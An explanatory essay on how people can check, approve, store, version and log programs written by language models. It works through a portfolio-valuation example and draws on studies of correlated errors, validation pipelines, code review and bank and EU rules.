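If two programs are each wrong on 5% of statements and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.25%. If the second program repeats half of the first one's errors, the figure is 2.5%, ten times as high.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all of them on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent,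 there would have been about 126 such inputs, given how often each program failed. The students had worked separately but still made mistakes in the same difficult cases.

Language models also share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, wrong answers picked at random would agree a third of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them. The models were answering questions, not writing programs, so the figure for code may differ.

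Dong's study of faulty programs also found that models overlap in what they miss. Three models failed to flag 57 of the 110 faulty programs in any of twenty readings, and six models failed to flag 32 in any of forty. Two models later judged that the task description didn't settle the correct output in 44 of the 57 cases. Another reader can't reliably find an error if the description permits the program's behaviour.

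A further experiment suggests that clarifying the task can help. For 32 of the programs the auditor had not flagged, Dong had a model add one rule to the task description and then asked the auditor to read the same code again. The auditor now found the fault in nine. In the other 23, the added rule contradicted the hidden tests, so the clarification was wrong. The nine successes came from only five problems, too few to establish the size of the effect.

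A second program is most useful if its author works from the original request and never sees the first program. Otherwise, the second program may repeat the first author's interpretation. It also helps to use a different method or data source, such as valuing the portfolio from the client's purchase records and the exchange's prices. If the request is only "value the portfolio", both authors may still choose the statement's prices, so the client should first specify the valuation date.

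## Approving a program, keeping it and running it again

The broker sends a new statement every month. Once the client has settled the valuation date and checked a program, they can ask the model for a new program each month or keep the approved one and run it again.

Much generated code runs only once. Pawlak and colleagues cite the records of one developer, whose coding agents wrote some 350,000 lines over eight months that ran once and were not kept. Those lines made up about a quarter of all the code the agents wrote.

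### Twelve programs or one

Suppose that 2% of the programs that pass the client's checks are still wrong, and that a wrong program gets the total wrong on every statement. If the client uses a new program each month, the chance of at least one wrong total in a year is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. If the client uses one program all year, the chance is 2%, but a wrong program would make all twelve totals wrong. The expected number of wrong totals is 0.24 a year either way.

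Keeping a program reduces errors only if the client reviews it. A client with twelve hours a year for checking can spend them all on one stored program instead of spending one hour on each of twelve new ones. If the client finds a mistake in the stored program, one correction fixes every later valuation, and the client knows which earlier ones to recalculate. Reusing stored code also avoids programs that fail to run, which was the main reason *VerifiQuant* answered more ordinary questions with its stored formulas than with newly written ones.

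Pawlak and colleagues acknowledge one advantage of writing a new program each time, which is that a model that looks at each new file can adapt to changes in it, while a stored program keeps doing what it did before. Reuse therefore assumes that later statements have the same layout, that the fields still mean the same thing, and that the portfolio contains no new kinds of holding. Reuse also doesn't help with questions that people ask only once.

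### Four stages before deployment

Trooskens and colleagues designed their system for workflows that run thousands of times, such as billing and insurance approvals. Somebody describes the workflow in a structured file, and the model writes a short piece of business logic, usually 20 to 50 lines. The software inserts it into a tested template that already handles matters such as database access. The complete program then goes through four stages:

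1. Security: scanners look for known weaknesses, such as passwords in the code.
2. Syntax: software parses the code, checks that the types of the values fit together and looks for suspicious patterns.
3. Execution: the program runs in a sandbox on test inputs. It has to finish, handle errors and return output with the right structure.
4. Accuracy: software compares the output with known correct answers, using a threshold that depends on the task.

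If a stage fails, the model receives the errors and rewrites the code. In the paper's pseudocode, the rewritten program then moves on to the next stage, so it could miss the security scan, which only the earlier version passed. The real system may well start again from the first stage, and anyone copying the design should make sure theirs does.

The researchers tested the system on 400 tasks. In each task, a program had to choose the right function and fill in its inputs from a request in ordinary language. The system completed 384 of them.

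They also calculated when a stored program becomes cheaper than asking the model directly. Writing the program took 9,600 tokens, and a direct answer took 552 tokens per request:

9,600 ÷ 552 ≈ 17.4

The stored program therefore saves tokens from the 18th run onwards. After 1,000 runs, it has used about one fifty-seventh as many.

This calculation leaves out the cost of people's time. At the paper's prices, a direct answer costs about 2.15 cents, so the first 17 runs save only 37 cents. If a reviewer spends one hour on the program and charges $100, the savings on model calls cover that fee after about 4,650 runs. A client with one statement a month would need almost 390 years to reach that number. Such a client would keep a program to avoid having a new one reviewed every month.

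### Full reliability after deployment

Trooskens and colleagues tested programs on tasks with known correct answers, and the accuracy stage removed the 16 programs that didn't match them. They report that the remaining 384, which had passed all four stages, were 100% reliable, but this follows from removing every program that gave a wrong answer on those tasks.

The paper calls the 100% a "simulated ablation". An ablation normally measures what happens when part of a system is missing, but the researchers seem to have worked out what the validation stages would have achieved, without following deployed programs over time. They did find that direct answers were 95% reproducible, while the stored programs gave the same output every time, which shows that the programs are deterministic but not that their output is correct.

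The failure rate of the 384 programs on new requests is unknown. The client faces the same limit on a smaller scale. A program that matches the printed totals of twelve past statements could still fail on up to 22% of statements, at 95% confidence.

### Where model calls had to stay

The second test used 5,680 invoices from hundreds of suppliers, and text recognition had garbled many of them. The systems had to find key fields, such as the date and total, and the individual items:

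| System | Key fields correct | Items correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stored program with fixed text patterns | 20.3% | 59.7% |
| Stored program that asks a model to read the fields | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| Model reads the invoice directly | 80.0% | 74.5% |

The fixed patterns found only 9.2% of currency amounts. One set of patterns can't easily cover hundreds of layouts, so Pawlak and colleagues' statement reader keeps a separate program for each bank's layout.

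Approving a stored program covers less if the program calls a model. The order of the steps and the calculations stay fixed, but the values that the model extracts can vary between runs or change when the provider updates the model. Trooskens and colleagues check that each extracted value has the right form, but concede that this can't detect a wrong value in the right form. If the model reads 127,937.50 as 121,937.50, the software will accept it. The client therefore has to reconcile the figures on every run, even if the program hasn't changed.

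### A renamed column and a change of units

The program that ranked bird species by damage shows how stored code handles changing data. The model worked from a description that gave the range of each numeric column, all the values in columns with few distinct ones, and the number of distinct values and three examples for other text columns.

The model's program lists the two columns it needs, "Wildlife Species" and "Cost Total $", and the software stores this list with the code. If somebody has renamed either column in the next year's file, the column check fails before the program runs, and the user can ask the model to repair the code.

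This check doesn't catch a switch in units to thousands of dollars. The ranking would stay the same, so a user who only wants to know which species comes first might not notice it either.

A new category can also make the results wrong. If the new file lists some geese under a second name, the program will treat them as a separate species and may rank both names too low.

Pawlak and colleagues suggest keeping the description of the original table and comparing it with a description of the new file. The highest cost in the original table is 7,043,545. If the new file gave costs in thousands, that figure would be about 7,044, and the software could warn the user about the change. But the highest cost also varies from year to year, so somebody has to choose how large a change triggers a warning, and there may be false alarms. The comparison also can't detect when a code's meaning changes but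 its values stay the same. The researchers haven't yet tested how well this works.

Programs that fetch data from outside services can break when those services change without notice. Pawlak and colleagues cite a study of 2,224 versions of web interfaces, which found that 87.3% of the interfaces that introduced incompatible changes had not first marked the affected operations as outdated.

A list of the kinds of holding that the approval covers would probably help the portfolio program most. If the list contains only shares, the calculation stops when the client first holds a bond, before the program can overvalue the bond a hundredfold.

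### Fingerprints, versions and logs

Approval applies to one exact text, so the software needs a way to recognise that text. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing even one character produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A launcher can compare the program with the approved fingerprint before running it in the sandbox:

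```python
import hashlib

code = open("program.py", "rb").read()
if hashlib.sha256(code).hexdigest() != APPROVED:
    raise SystemExit("This is not the approved program")
exec(compile(code, "program.py", "exec"))
```

Like the static checker, the launcher runs the same text it has checked. The approved fingerprint must be stored where neither the model nor the program can change it.

A matching fingerprint shows that the program is the approved one, not that it is correct. It also covers only the program's own text. A new library version, a looser tolerance or a wider bound can change the outcome while the fingerprint stays the same. The client should therefore approve these together and log all of them for every run:

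| Log entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Program | Fingerprint, date of approval and name of the approver |
| Environment | Hash of the container image, which fixes Python and its libraries |
| Settings | Fingerprint of the file with the bounds and tolerances |
| Input | Fingerprint of the statement and the place where the client keeps it |
| Result | 180,467.50 |
| Checks | Within 10% of last month's total; equal to the printed total |

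To repeat the valuation years later, an accountant needs these entries and the statement itself, because nobody can recover a file from its fingerprint.

If a model extracts values from the input, the log has to include them. *VerifiQuant* also logs the version of the formula, so anyone can repeat the calculation exactly. If the model read the original question again, it might choose a different formula.

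### When to approve again

| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| Somebody edits the program | Review the changed lines and repeat all the tests |
| A library or Python gets an update | Run past statements again and compare the totals |
| The statement has a new layout, unit or kind of holding | Add a test for it and review the lines that handle it |
| Somebody wants the total for a new purpose, such as a tax return | Check that the valuation date and prices suit that purpose |
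| The provider updates the model | Test again if the program calls the model; otherwise do nothing |
| A difference remains unexplained | Stop using the program until somebody finds the cause |
| A year has passed | Check that the original assumptions still hold |

Running the old and new versions of the program on the same past statements is an easy way to test a change. Their totals should differ only where the change was meant to have an effect. If the client adds a rule for bonds, for example, statements without bonds should give exactly the same totals as before.

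This comparison can miss errors in parts of the code that the test cases don't reach, as an experiment with *VerifiQuant* shows. The system can adapt a stored formula to a different convention, such as payments at the start of the month. It then runs the adapted formula on five sample inputs and checks whether the results have changed as expected. This test rejected 859 of 879 deliberately introduced faulty changes. Most of the 20 it accepted were in branches of the code that none of the five inputs reached. Past statements should therefore include at least one example of every case that the program treats differently.

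### Who checks the changes at Bloomberg

The financial data company Bloomberg has used language models to modernise old software on a large scale. Corchero, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* that the company switched to a more capable model during the project and gave it more freedom to write changes. Ordinary software continued to do all the automatic checking, because the team's working rule was to expand the model's role in generating changes but not in verifying them.

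In one campaign, the model helped move C++ projects to a different build system, the software that turns source code into a working program. The model only extracted information from the old configuration files, and the new ones came from fixed templates. Each project was then automatically built and tested before anyone was asked to review the change. In the other campaign, the model rewrote the packaging of Python programs, which specifies the libraries each program needs. A wrong library could pass every automatic check and cause a failure only when the program was in use.

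The campaigns produced 2,333 proposed changes, and the teams that owned the software accepted 729. They accepted 34.2% of the C++ changes but only 10.5% of the Python ones. Most of the changes they did not accept received no decision. Generating the changes was easier than reviewing, testing and deploying them, which took up the teams' time.

These projects changed how software is built and packaged, not how it calculates. Low acceptance is also weak evidence of the quality of the changes, because the work had low priority. Of the 51 Python projects whose teams rejected the proposed change, 34 later made it themselves. But the difference between the campaigns suggests that people are more willing to approve a change when software has already tested for most of what could go wrong.

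### What a reviewer can find

Experiments with spreadsheets give some idea of how many mistakes people find by reading. In a study published in 1999, Raymond Panko asked 60 students to inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Working alone, they found about 63% of the errors, and in groups of three about 83%. If each person had missed errors independently, three people would have found 95%, so they must have overlooked some of the same ones. Professional programmers might do better on code, but one careful reader may still miss some errors.

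Readers also find it easier to question a line that is present than to notice one that is missing. Trooskens and colleagues give an example, probably unintentionally, in a program that decides whether an insurer will pay for a GLP-1 drug (prescribed for diabetes and obesity). A model extracts several values from the patient's records, and fixed code applies the insurer's rules. The program approves anyone with type 2 diabetes. Other patients need a body mass index of at least 30 and an earlier treatment that failed.

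The specification requires the software to check that the body mass index is between 10 and 100. The printed program instead checks a blood sugar value, which plays no part in the decision. If the model misread an index of 27.5 as 275, the program would approve a patient without diabetes whose earlier treatment had failed. The missing check may be in the extraction code, which the paper doesn't print. Every line of the printed program looks reasonable, so a reader will notice the gap only by comparing the program with the specification point by point.

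Generated code can also be harder to read. The programs in the same study had an average cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program, of 23.8, compared with 8 for code written by people. A reviewer therefore has about three times as many paths to check. Pawlak and colleagues don't expect users to review every program, and they rely mainly on the sandbox for protection.

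A reviewer's time is best spent on questions that tests can't answer, such as whether the prices suit the purpose of the valuation. It helps to have the specification and a list of the assumptions next to the code. For later changes, the client should ask the model to edit the existing program. If the model rewrites the whole program to add one rule for bonds, the reviewer has to start again.

### Bank rules in the United States and Britain

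Banks have long had to manage the risk of faulty calculations, but their supervisors wrote most of the rules for statistical models. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the current American guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, on 17 April 2026, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software that doesn't rest on such theories. The guidance also doesn't cover generative or agentic AI.

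The portfolio program falls outside the definition because it only multiplies and adds. The language model that wrote it also falls outside the definition. A program that simulates a bank's possible losses would presumably count as a model, whoever or whatever wrote it. Banks generally validate such a model before its first use, monitor it afterwards and keep an inventory of their models. But the guidance isn't enforceable, and it doesn't mention generated code. A bank has to decide whether a newly generated version of an approved program counts as a new model.

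In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a separate framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI. It creates no new requirements. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, examiners may consider whether a bank keeps enough records to reconstruct significant actions by an AI system. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that a single validation may not be enough for systems whose outputs vary or whose behaviour changes with updates. That concern applies much more to a model that writes a new program for every question than to a stored program that runs without a model.

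The British rules come closer to covering the portfolio program. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) apply to banks allowed to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The principles also cover deterministic calculations that don't count as models. The regulator expects sound and clearly documented controls for these calculations. If one is complex and important to business decisions, the bank should consider applying the relevant rules for models.

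For models, the British regulator expects several of the practices described above:

- documentation that allows an independent expert to reproduce the results
- code that is accurate, controlled and auditable
- a procedure for approving important changes, including a comparison of results before and after
- regular revalidation

These principles took effect in May 2024, and since April 2026 the banks have also had to assess their stress-test models against them, according to the regulator's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026*. By August 2026 the Prudential Regulation Authority's online rulebook carried a notice that the statement had been updated, so the wording may have changed since 2023. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the principles predate the widespread use of generative AI and don't explicitly address all of its risks. The principles' standards for code don't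 distinguish between human and machine authors.

### Logs under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, as *VerifiQuant* explains. If such a system uses a language model to write a new program for each decision, a useful log would include the program as well as its result. Otherwise nobody could later tell how the system reached a particular figure.

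Article 12 applies to AI systems, but it doesn't specify whether a stored, fixed program is still part of one when the model that wrote it is no longer involved in running it. A firm has reason to keep the log either way, because it needs the same entries to repeat a calculation or trace an error.
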